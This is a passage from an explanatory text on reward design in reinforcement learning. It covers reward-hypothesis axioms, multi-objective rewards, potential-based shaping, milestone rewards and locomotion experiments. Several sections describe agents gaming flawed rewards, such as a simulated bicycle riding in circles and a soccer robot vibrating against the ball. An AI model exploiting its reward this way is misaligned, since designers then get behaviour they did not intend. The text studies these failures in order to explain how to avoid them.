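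u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and call the utility of t alone its reward, r(t). The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A),

which is the discounted return, built up one step at a time. It is slightly more general than the walker's return because the discount can vary from one experience to another.

Alice's goal that the robot check exactly one room violates the fifth axiom. If the robot has just checked the kitchen, she wants it to rest in the hall, but if it has just rested, she wants it to check. Its earlier action reverses her preference, and multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink it but not reverse it.

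The reward hypothesis therefore holds for exactly the goals that satisfy the axioms, but people can disagree about whether real goals do. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values such as happiness and justice, which may not be comparable even though a designer who writes a reward has to compare them.

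Later work has adapted the axioms to other kinds of training. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a version of the fifth axiom for a fixed discount. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) starts from related axioms and derives an equation for agents that keep some randomness in their choices.

### One number or several

Vamplew and colleagues argued that a reward should be a vector, with a separate number for each objective. A self-driving car, for example, has to trade travel time against energy use and the risk of harm. Silver and colleagues had already written that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as aversion to risk.

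Vamplew and colleagues accepted the point about weighted combinations but objected that such combinations can miss good compromises. Suppose three ways of driving score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If the two weights add up to 1, the compromise always gets 4 and the better of the two extremes gets at least 5, so no weighting selects the compromise.

This objection is weaker if the car can choose at random. A coin toss between the two extremes scores (5, 5) on average, which beats the compromise on both objectives. The general reason, given in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the average scores achievable in a discounted MDP form a convex set, and every efficient point on its boundary is optimal under some weighting. But with equal weights, each extreme also scores 5, so the reward provides no incentive to balance the two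 objectives. A designer who cares about balance needs a nonlinear rule, and the best policy under such a rule may well be a mixture. For rules that combine K average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough.

Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if some weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore can't express a goal such as "maximize the worse of two scores", where each score comes from a different reward.

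Skalse and Abate also found that Silver and colleagues were wrong about risk, at least for Markov rewards that must work on every possible trajectory. A cautious designer might prefer a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. An agent would share this caution if a new reward made its return a suitably curved function of the old one, with large returns counting for less. Skalse and Abate proved that no such reward exists for discount factors of at least 0.5. The new return can only be the old one rescaled and shifted, which leaves the agent's attitude to gambles unchanged. A state with more memory can help here too, because whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much reward the agent has collected so far.

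Vamplew and colleagues also give strict priorities as an example. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) studied a "safety first" condition under which any chance of a catastrophe is worse than every safe prospect. This violates continuity, since no gamble that includes the catastrophe can be exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome. They proved that such preferences need a reward with two numbers, where the agent uses the second only to break ties in the first.

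In a known environment, though, a single number may still select the right policy. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on controlling the behavior of trained policies, proves that with finitely many options, weighting the top priority heavily enough selects the same option as ranking the priorities strictly. If a reckless route gains 45 points of speed and loses 1 point of safety, any safety weight above 45 rules it out. If it loses only 0.01 points of safety, the weight has to exceed 4,500. A designer who doesn't know how small the risks will be can't be sure a weight is large enough.

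In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) used a reward with two numbers to express the XOR task. In the robot's version, each rest adds 1 to the first total and subtracts 1 from the second, and checking changes neither. A policy is acceptable if the first total is at least 2 and the second is at least −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that rests in only one room ends with about 5 and −5 and passes. One that never rests fails with 0 and 0, and one that always rests fails with 10 and −10. The second total is always the negative of the first, so it adds no information. Miura's method works because it requires the discounted total of rest to lie between 2 and 8 instead of maximizing it.

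Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that the value of food or water to an animal depends on whether it is hungry or thirsty. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), several drives do not refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine them and the state can include hunger and thirst. Goals with minimum requirements are a harder case for the hypothesis. Mixing a plan whose average risk exceeds a limit with a safe plan may bring the risk within that limit and reverse the designer's preference, which violates the independence axiom.

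The most practical argument for vector rewards is that they let an agent track each objective separately, so it can adapt quickly when its user's priorities change. An agent that receives only the total reward has to learn again. The expressivity theorems do not address this advantage.

### One reward across many environments

Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Skalse and Abate identified a large class of such tasks, which they call modal because they concern what the agent could do. One example is "always be able to return to the start". In a house where the cellar door locks behind the robot, Alice can penalize entering the cellar. In another house, the pantry door may lock instead. Penalizing both rooms in every house would discourage harmless visits, so no reward that depends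 only on rooms and actions works in every house.

A richer environment can therefore make reward design harder. Alice could let the reward depend on the house, but then she, or a program she writes, would have to work out which doors lock in each one. Moving forward is an easier goal in this respect, because the walker's reward for speed means the same thing on any terrain.

None of these theorems predicts what a learner will acquire. Abel and colleagues set aside how reward affects learning, and that effect can be large, as the small penalty in Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible-path experiments showed. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences, which can differ in form and still have the same meaning. Two rewards have the same meaning if they rank policies identically, but one may be much easier to learn from.

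Abel and colleagues ran one small learning experiment, in a 4-by-3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 percent chance of slipping sideways on each move. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable and used an algorithm to compute a reward that expressed them. Q-learning, a standard method, soon learned one of the two policies from this reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behavior, because that reward makes other policies optimal. The algorithm that computed the first reward needed the grid's exact transition probabilities and both acceptable policies, so a designer could not use it to obtain behavior that nobody had thought of.

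## Reward shaping, and the choice between sparse and dense rewards

A reward defines the task, since it determines which policies are best, and it also guides learning, since the agent improves by comparing the rewards it receives. The expressivity theorems don't address how well a reward guides learning. For example, a reward for finishing an obstacle course can define the task exactly, but it doesn't help a walker that can't yet stand, because the walker never receives it.

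A sparse reward arrives only at rare events such as success. A dense reward arrives at most steps and measures progress. Reward shaping adds terms to the reward that guide learning toward a goal another term already defines. It can greatly speed up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns to do. In 1999, researchers described a kind of added term that never changes which policies are optimal.

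### How long random actions take to find a reward

In a corridor with a single reward at the far end, an untrained agent steps left or right with equal probability. Every step earns zero until the agent reaches the end, so until then the rewards don't favor either direction. If the end is d steps away, the chance of walking straight there is (1/2)ᵈ.

An agent that takes a wrong step may still arrive later. It needs d(d + 1) steps on average if a wrong step moves it back one cell (or leaves it in place against the closed end), and 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 2 if a wrong step returns it to the start.

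| Steps to the end | Chance of walking straight there | Average steps if a mistake costs one cell | Average steps if a mistake costs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 110 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 420 | 2,097,150 |

Both corridors have the same reward, but at 20 steps one takes about 5,000 times as long to explore as the other. How sparse a reward is in practice therefore also depends on the environment. AlphaZero could learn Go from a reward that came only at the end of the game because every game has a winner, even when both players move at random. A designer can also keep the reward unchanged and start some episodes near the end of the corridor. Varied terrain with some easy stretches may have a similar effect.

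The alternative is to reward progress. If every step to the right earns something, the agent can learn from its very first step.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it earned the reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal and lost none of it on the rest.

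The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simplified example with a few states. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A step forward and a step back therefore earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough can collect more than any finite reward for reaching the goal. The lecture *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a similar failure in a soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball and ends up vibrating against it without ever trying to score.

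Klassen's bicycle stops circling if a step back subtracts the bonus of 3 that a step forward added. The round trip then earns a total reward of −2, as it did before the bonus was introduced.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, which works like height on a map. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

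F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

To prove it, follow the agent through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the discounted extra rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so these terms cancel. What remains is

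γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping then lowers the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can't affect where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same, which proves the theorem.

The same reasoning applies to single actions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. With shaping, it becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action in each state stays the best. As Klassen notes, this relation holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

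Shaping needs an extra condition when episodes end, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer shrinks to zero and the agent's actions may determine where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of zero, the shaped reward is 900 for entering the first and 109 for entering the second, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward.

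Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. An earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the last step, fails because a designer could put the same misleading potentials one step earlier.

This condition also separates guidance from the task itself. Velocity is distance divided by time, so without discounting, the walker's rewards for forward velocity add up to 125 times the distance covered. These rewards are differences in a potential based on position, but the potential is not set to zero at the end. Setting it to zero would cancel everything the walker had earned by moving, which would be correct only if distance were a hint toward some other goal rather than the goal itself.

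### A corridor with five cells

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts in cell 1, and entering cell 5 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Cells 1 to 4 have potentials of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and cell 5 has a potential of zero because the episode ends there. A step from cell 1 to cell 2 then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and a step back from cell 3 to cell 2 earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2.

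| Step | Direct path | Reward with shaping | Path with one step back | Reward with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 | 0.8 | 1 → 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | 0.7 | 2 → 3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | 0.6 | 3 → 2 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 4 → 5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 2 → 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | | | 3 → 4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | | | 4 → 5 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| **Return with shaping** | | **6.29** | | **4.90** |
| **Return without shaping** | | **7.29** | | **5.90** |

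Shaping lowers both returns by 1, the potential of the starting cell, so the direct path's return is still 1.39 higher. But the agent now gets useful information at every step, including a penalty for turning back.

A bonus like the bicycle's, used in place of the potential, would reward every step to the right without penalizing steps to the left. If the bonus is 1, walking straight to the goal is still the best policy. If it is 3, the agent gets a return of 18.5 by walking to cell 4 and then stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, compared with 17.6 for walking straight to the goal. With γ = 0.99, even a bonus of 1 keeps the agent from the goal.

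Ng and colleagues proved that the potential form is necessary when the designer knows nothing further about the environment. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling by a positive constant, may then make a worse policy optimal. In Parr's version of the result, every added term that lacks the potential form changes the optimal policy in at least one MDP. Such a term may still be harmless in the designer's own MDP, as the bonus of 1 was with γ = 0.9, so a designer who knows the environment well can safely use bonuses that the theorem does not cover.

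### Shaping as a first guess about value

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without touching the reward. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After each step it corrects the entry for the action just taken by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards, while another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The shaped learner's error contains the extra terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because they are in its reward. The other learner's error contains the same terms because they are in its table. If both learners have the same experiences, they therefore make the same corrections at every step.

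They also behave alike, because the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the entries for one state, and adding the same number to all of them leaves those differences unchanged. This complicates dividing credit between reward and environment. The same change in behavior can come from the reward row of the walker's table of design choices or from the row for the algorithm and its initial settings, and an observer of the agent could not tell which.

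The equivalence means that results about starting values also apply to shaping. Wiewiora cites work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks where the agent must find a goal. If the agent's initial estimates are too low, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial growth, because each place the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to others. Grześ describes a similar, later result by Asmuth and colleagues for R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and treats unfamiliar states as extremely valuable. They argued that shaping preserves the optimism on which R-max's guarantees of efficient learning depend, provided that Φ(s) is never below the state's true optimal value.

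The ideal potential of a state equals its optimal value. Parr notes that value iteration, a method of calculating values in a known MDP, would then finish after one round. But a designer who knew the optimal values would have little left to teach the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested a grid in which a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was the negative of the number of steps still needed to reach the goal, estimated as the distance divided by 0.8. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The potential depended on how many it had collected, so the state had to include a record of the flags.

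### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem concerns which policies are optimal, but a real agent stops training long before it has compared them all. In the five-cell corridor, suppose the designer gets the potential backwards and assigns 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the first four cells. The best policy is still to walk right, but the first step in that direction earns −1.3, while bumping into the wall behind the starting cell earns −0.4. Parr calls the damage limited because the optimal policy survives, but an agent that trains only briefly may learn to stay by the wall.

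Many algorithms train a neural network policy by adjusting it in the direction that raises expected return fastest, called the gradient. Potential-based shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same constant, so it doesn't change the gradient. An algorithm that could compute the gradient exactly would learn the same behavior at the same speed with or without shaping. Actual algorithms estimate the gradient from a limited number of episodes, often with the help of a second network that predicts future reward. Both the noise in these estimates and the errors of the second network depend on the shaping. Shaping can therefore lead training to a different gait or route even though it doesn't change how policies rank. It can also decide between equally good policies. If two routes around a pillar are equally long, a potential that is higher on the left will tend to send the agent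 left.

Many terms in working reward functions are not potential-based. The walker's torque penalty and its bonus for staying healthy, for example, are part of the task the agent is trained on. Designers usually tune the weights of such terms by trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight simple checks for flaws in a reward, applied them to published rewards for self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of them.

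Booth and colleagues reported in 2023 that hand-tuned rewards can also overfit to one learning algorithm, working well with the algorithm used for tuning and poorly with another. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests one way this could happen. A potential that makes up for one learner's low starting estimates would make the estimates of a learner that already starts high far too high. Crediting a behavior to "the reward" is therefore risky when only one algorithm has been tested.

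### Rewards for milestones

Rewarding milestones falls between rewarding only the final outcome and rewarding every step. Craftax is a game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and armor, and fights its way down through a dungeon. It has 67 achievements, and each earns a reward only the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode, so the agent can't keep collecting reward by going in circles, as the bicycle did.

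In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) tested random behavior by running an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. The network never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements. It placed a stone in about 1 percent of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4 percent. Cornelisse then trained a 14-million-parameter network from scratch for 20 billion steps with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The trained agent earned 71 percent of the maximum return. It learned to craft armor and cast fireballs, and it reached level 6 of the dungeon. In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* had reported that trained algorithms had reached only the first four levels.

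A score under a single reward function cannot show how much the milestones contributed. But the random episodes suggest that an agent like this one needed them, since a reward only for defeating the final boss would have been zero throughout those episodes. Each achievement the agent masters makes others reachable, so its chance of finding the next reward keeps rising beyond what random play would reach. The game's own structure supplies this sequence, in which wood leads to a pickaxe and a pickaxe leads to stone, and the designers attached a reward to each step.

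Rewarding milestones does not make every milestone easy to reach. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a PPO agent in Craftax-Classic, a smaller version of the game. After 10 billion training steps, the agent unlocked nearly every achievement in each episode but still struggled to eat a plant it had grown and to collect a diamond, the achievements at the end of the longest chains of steps. It found a diamond in 35 percent of 10,000 test episodes.

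Designers must take care with milestone rewards if the agent can repeat the events. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) trains agents to make an iron pickaxe in randomly generated Minecraft worlds. It rewards twelve events, each with a point value and a cap. A log earns 1 point, up to four times per episode, a stone pickaxe earns 20 once, and the iron pickaxe earns 30. Without the caps, an agent could keep earning points by chopping wood. With them, the total is 140 points, but an agent can earn 110 of them without making the iron pickaxe, so the milestones make up most of the task. The milestones also give the agent the recipe, so the order in which it gathers and crafts is much less surprising than it would be under a reward for the pickaxe alone.

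### Outcome and intermediate rewards for search agents

Developers face the same choice when they train language models to answer questions by searching. The model writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and may search again before it answers. An outcome-only reward scores just the final answer, so two failed attempts score the same even if one found most of the evidence and the other found none.

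Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, compared this with rewards for finding evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 14,000 questions. For each question, they recorded the smaller questions it contained and the Wikipedia passages that answered them. They trained the model with GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same question (here five) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every condition used the same model, questions, search engine and training budget.

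One of their signals, coverage, measures the share of the smaller questions for which the model has found the evidence. A stricter version counts a piece of evidence only after the model has found the pieces it depends on. For example, one question asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. In one search, the model identified the king and found that Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but it found no evidence that Narathu was the king's father. Coverage was 0.67, and the stricter measure was 0.33.

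Huang and colleagues also varied whether the credit was added to the score of the whole attempt or given to the query that had found the evidence. The results are average scores, in percent, over seven sets of test questions. The score measures how well the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Reward for evidence | Added to the whole attempt | Credited to the query |
|---|---|---|
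| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |

The score was 51.25 with the outcome-only reward. Every version improved on this, but the signal that did better under one method of assigning credit did worse under the other. This is another interaction, here between two factors in how the reward enters training. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the coverage credit among attempts at the same question, so that queries received credit for evidence other queries had found, the score fell from 54.34 to 52.22. Most of the gain therefore depended on crediting the right query.

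None of these rewards is potential-based shaping in the strict sense. The rewards for new evidence add up to the final coverage, which is the term that Grześ's condition removes. If Huang and colleagues had set the potential to zero at the end and added the undiscounted shaping to the score of the whole attempt, the scores of all five attempts at a question would have changed by the same amount. GRPO compares attempts only with each other, so the shaping would have had no effect. A reward of this kind can help here only by breaking the theorem's conditions, which makes the search for evidence part of the task.

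On 1,200 further questions, the model trained with coverage credit for its queries found 32.0 percent of the evidence on average, compared with 27.5 percent for the model trained with the outcome-only reward. It made only slightly more searches (2.55 per question instead of 2.45). When the two models had found the same share of the evidence, the one trained with coverage credit did not consistently give better answers. The model had improved at finding evidence, which the extra credit rewarded, but there was little sign that it used the evidence better.

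Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, rewarded only the final answer and varied how much partial credit they gave. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model about a fifth the size, three times under each of three rewards. The first gave credit only for an exact match with the correct answer. The second gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the third did the same but gave at least 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The best run raised the share of exactly correct answers on seven benchmarks from 9.2 to 35.2 percent. At equal training length, the exact-match reward produced the worst results for every random seed, even when results were measured by exact matches.

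The corridor arithmetic suggests that one reason is that the same reward is much sparser for a weak model. If a model gets a question exactly right 9 percent of the time, all five attempts in a group fail 62 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups under GRPO. If it is right half the time, all five attempts get the same score in only 6 percent of groups. But sparsity cannot be the whole explanation for why intermediate rewards help. Huang and colleagues tested this on their 4-billion-parameter model. Removing the coverage credit from groups in which all answers had tied lowered the score by only 0.32 points, while keeping it in those groups alone lowered the score by 2.27. Most of the benefit therefore came from groups in which the outcome reward already distinguished good attempts from bad ones.

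Other studies have reached different conclusions. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Jin and colleagues that found limited gains from rewarding intermediate searches. Jayadas and colleagues cite an experiment on models of 3 billion parameters and more in which partial credit did worse than exact matching because the models stopped giving final answers. Partial credit did better only after the experimenters added a penalty on the model's actions. The 0.8-billion-parameter model kept giving final answers even without the minimum reward for a well-formed answer, and partial credit also did better in an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. Neither model size nor the minimum reward explains the difference, and Jayadas and colleagues leave open what would predict it.

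## Demonstrations: simulated bodies trained on varied terrain

The methods described so far make a task easier to learn by changing its reward. A designer can also keep the reward simple and vary the terrain. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Nicolas Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated bodies to move forward over obstacle courses, to test whether the bodies would learn skills such as jumping without being rewarded for those skills.

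### Three bodies and five kinds of terrain

The simplest body, the planar walker, is much like Gymnasium's two-legged walker, and both have six powered joints. The quadruped, which moves in three dimensions, has eight powered joints, and the humanoid has 21. The courses contained hurdles, gaps, walls to weave around, platforms hovering above the ground, and "variable terrain" such as ramps and hills. Each course had either one kind of obstacle or a mix of several. A program generated a new course for every episode from ranges the experimenters set, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing one course.

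The agents could sense the ground ahead. The planar walker, for example, received 50 height measurements of the ground from 2 meters behind it to 8 meters ahead. The policy networks had one part for information about the body and another for information about the terrain. With this design, they learned much faster than an ordinary network.

The planar walker learned to jump over gaps and over hurdles nearly as tall as itself, and to crouch under platforms. These skills appeared reliably across random seeds, which set the initial network and other chance events in training. The quadruped learned to jump over gaps, to turn left or right at walls, and to distinguish obstacles it could climb from those it had to walk around. Variable terrain was surprisingly hard for it because its legs are short compared with the bumps. The humanoid also learned to jump gaps and weave between walls, though much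 less consistently.

Heess and colleagues gave two explanations for why varied ground should help. First, it provides an implicit curriculum. An untrained agent has almost no chance of clearing a tall hurdle, but on a course with hurdles of many heights, it will clear a low one by luck and earn reward for the distance beyond it. It is then better prepared for a slightly taller one. Second, agents trained in a single setting overfit to it. Many odd gaits work on one flat track, and a small change to the reward may replace one with another. Varied ground penalizes the gaits that work only on that track. If this is right, richer terrain should also make the exact choice of reward less important.

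### What the rewards contain

The rewards are short and depend mainly on forward speed:

planar walker: r = 10v + 0.5n − |h − 1.2| − 10[h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²

quadruped: r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

humanoid: r = min(v, 4) − 0.005(v² + w²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

Here v is the forward speed in meters per second and w is the sideways speed. The number n measures how upright the torso is, from 1 (upright) to −1 (upside down). The torso's height above the feet is h, the distance from the center line of the track is y, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques. The square bracket equals 1 when the torso is less than 0.3 meters above the feet and 0 otherwise. In the humanoid's formula, 4 is the usual value of a speed limit.

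The reward terms are easiest to compare when converted into forward speed. For the planar walker, being upright instead of upside down adds as much reward as moving 0.1 meters per second faster. Holding the torso half a meter too low reduces the reward as much as slowing down by 0.05 meters per second, and letting it sink below 0.3 meters reduces the reward more than slowing down by 1 meter per second. The quadruped's reward is the planar walker's divided by ten, without the two terms for torso height. Heess and colleagues write that they also penalized the quadruped for leaving the center of the track, but its reward formula has no such term.

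The humanoid gets no extra reward for running faster than 4 meters per second. Each step it spends 2 meters from the center line reduces its reward by 0.2, about a fifth of what it gets for walking at 1 meter per second. The final 0.02 is a bonus for every step before it falls.

The designers therefore rewarded more than forward progress. The planar walker and the quadruped were also rewarded for staying upright, and the planar walker for keeping its torso about 1.2 meters above its feet, so an upright gait is only partly emergent. Jumping, crouching and turning are better examples of emergent behavior, because no reward term describes them. The planar walker loses some reward while it crouches, because its torso leaves the preferred height, and the humanoid loses some when it leaves the center line to go around a wall. Both losses are small compared with the reward for the forward progress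 that follows.

Heess and colleagues adapted these rewards from earlier work without tuning them carefully, which is why the rewards differ between bodies. They never changed a body's reward to get a different behavior from it. But earlier researchers had already chosen most of the terms, so the rewards may include some tuning done before the 2017 experiments.

### The two comparisons, and the humanoid

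Heess and colleagues trained planar walkers on one of two kinds of hurdle course. One kind had high and low hurdles in random order, and the other had hurdles that grew taller along the course. During training, they tested the walkers on an easy course with low hurdles and a hard one with tall hurdles. The walker trained on rising hurdles improved faster on both. A likely reason is that it reached the tall hurdles only after clearing low ones, so it spent less time failing at obstacles far beyond its ability.

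This result supports ordering obstacles by difficulty. It is weaker evidence for the implicit curriculum, because both courses had a range of heights. A direct test would have compared training on hurdles of mixed heights with training on tall hurdles alone. Heess and colleagues expected training on tall hurdles alone to fail, but the comparison they report did not include that condition.

In another experiment, Heess and colleagues trained planar walkers and quadrupeds either on flat ground or on hurdles, then tested them with changed friction, rubble, slopes, and stronger or weaker actuators, none of which either group had encountered in training. The agents trained on hurdles did notably better in some of these tests, and the researchers describe the overall result as a trend. The reward was the same in both groups, so it cannot explain the difference. Chance might explain part of it,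 since the results come from "representative" policies rather than averages over many runs. Hurdles are also both harder and more varied than flat ground, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety.

The humanoid's behavior varied widely between seeds, even with identical settings. Some agents learned more slowly or reached lower final returns, which suggests that they had become stuck on an inferior solution. Others behaved differently without these deficits and had simply found other ways to move. Heess and colleagues obtained several good humanoids for each terrain, but the results were sensitive to the learning algorithm, the exploration method, the initial weights, the reward and the rule for ending an episode. This counts somewhat against the overfitting explanation, which implies that varied terrain should make such details matter less. The terrain may still have reduced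 the sensitivity, but measuring that would require training humanoids on flat ground with the same changes in settings.

Heess and colleagues concluded that richer environments are likely to improve the quality and robustness of learned behavior, but added that they "do not claim that environmental variations will be sufficient". They varied the terrain but trained each body with only one reward, so their results don't show how much the posture terms contributed or whether varied ground makes the choice of reward less important.

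### One set of rewards for nine robots

Another way to change the environment is to change the body, which Sutton and Barto's textbook counts as part of it. Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020), in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, trained nine kinds of robot with the same algorithm, settings and rewards. The robots had two, three, four or six legs. One of the two-legged robots also had arms, and two had wheels. The reward for walking was

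r = speed of the torso + 0.5 × average speed of the feet + 0.1 × uprightness,

where both speeds are measured in the commanded direction and count for less when the torso spins.

The two-legged robots walked forward at 1.2 to 1.45 meters per second, and the one with arms swung them to keep its balance. The six-legged robot reached 0.59 meters per second, while the three-legged one barely moved, at 0.01 meters per second. On uneven tiles, the two-legged robots coped with height differences of about 1 centimeter, the four-legged robot with 4 centimeters, and the six-legged robot with up to 20 centimeters.

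Hafner and colleagues then replaced the flat feet on two of the bipedal robots with unpowered wheels, like those of inline skates. With the same reward and a similar amount of training, these robots learned to skate. The reward has no term for skating, so the change from walking must come from the new feet.

The wheels slightly changed what the reward measured, though the formula stayed the same. The robots had no direct sensor for speed, so Hafner and colleagues estimated it from the joint angles by assuming that the lowest point of the feet stays still on the ground. On the skating robots, they put the reference points on the rims of the wheels and also had to measure how the wheels turned.

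Skating is evidence that an environment's structure can determine which behavior a reward produces. It provides little evidence about variety, because each robot trained with only one body and, in most experiments, on flat ground.

### Rewarding arrival instead of speed

Many learned controllers for legged robots train on velocity tracking, a reward for moving at a commanded velocity. A robot that jumps over a gap has to speed up before the jump and slows down when it lands, and it loses reward for both. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, instead rewarded a simulated version of the four-legged robot ANYmal for arriving. Each episode sets a target 1 to 5 meters away and lasts six seconds. During the last second only, the robot earns a reward proportional to

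1 / (1 + d²),

where d is its distance from the target. It is free to choose its route, its gait and its speed along the way.

Rudin and colleagues compared this reward with a velocity-tracking reward and a version that rewards closeness to the target at every step. They trained a separate policy for each reward on each of six terrains. The table gives the hardest version of its terrain that each policy crossed in at least 95 percent of attempts.

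| Terrain | Velocity tracking | Closeness at every step | Closeness in the last second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs (height of a step) | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope (angle) | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps (height) | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles to walk around (length) | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap (width) | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit to climb out of (depth) | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

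This comes close to the crossed experiment that Heess and colleagues did not run, and it shows a large interaction between terrain and reward. With the arrival reward instead of velocity tracking, the robot could handle slopes about a third steeper, but gaps eight times as wide and pits more than nine times as deep. Rewarding closeness at every step worked worse than velocity tracking on stairs and slopes but far better on gaps and pits, a reversal like the one in Lewontin's fruit-fly data. Training on gaps led to long jumps only when the reward left the robot free to change its speed. The planar walker and the quadruped in the 2017 experiments had that freedom, since their rewards favored going faster without setting a target speed.

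The difference may not be due entirely to the reward. For the arrival reward, Rudin and colleagues shortened the episodes from 20 seconds to 6 and collected more experience before each update, because a change of random seed could otherwise ruin a training run. They trained the velocity-tracking policy largely as in an earlier study. But the scoring favored velocity tracking, since a robot using that policy could fall after crossing the terrain and still be counted as successful. The table also compares kinds of terrain, so it does not measure the benefit of training on many kinds at once.

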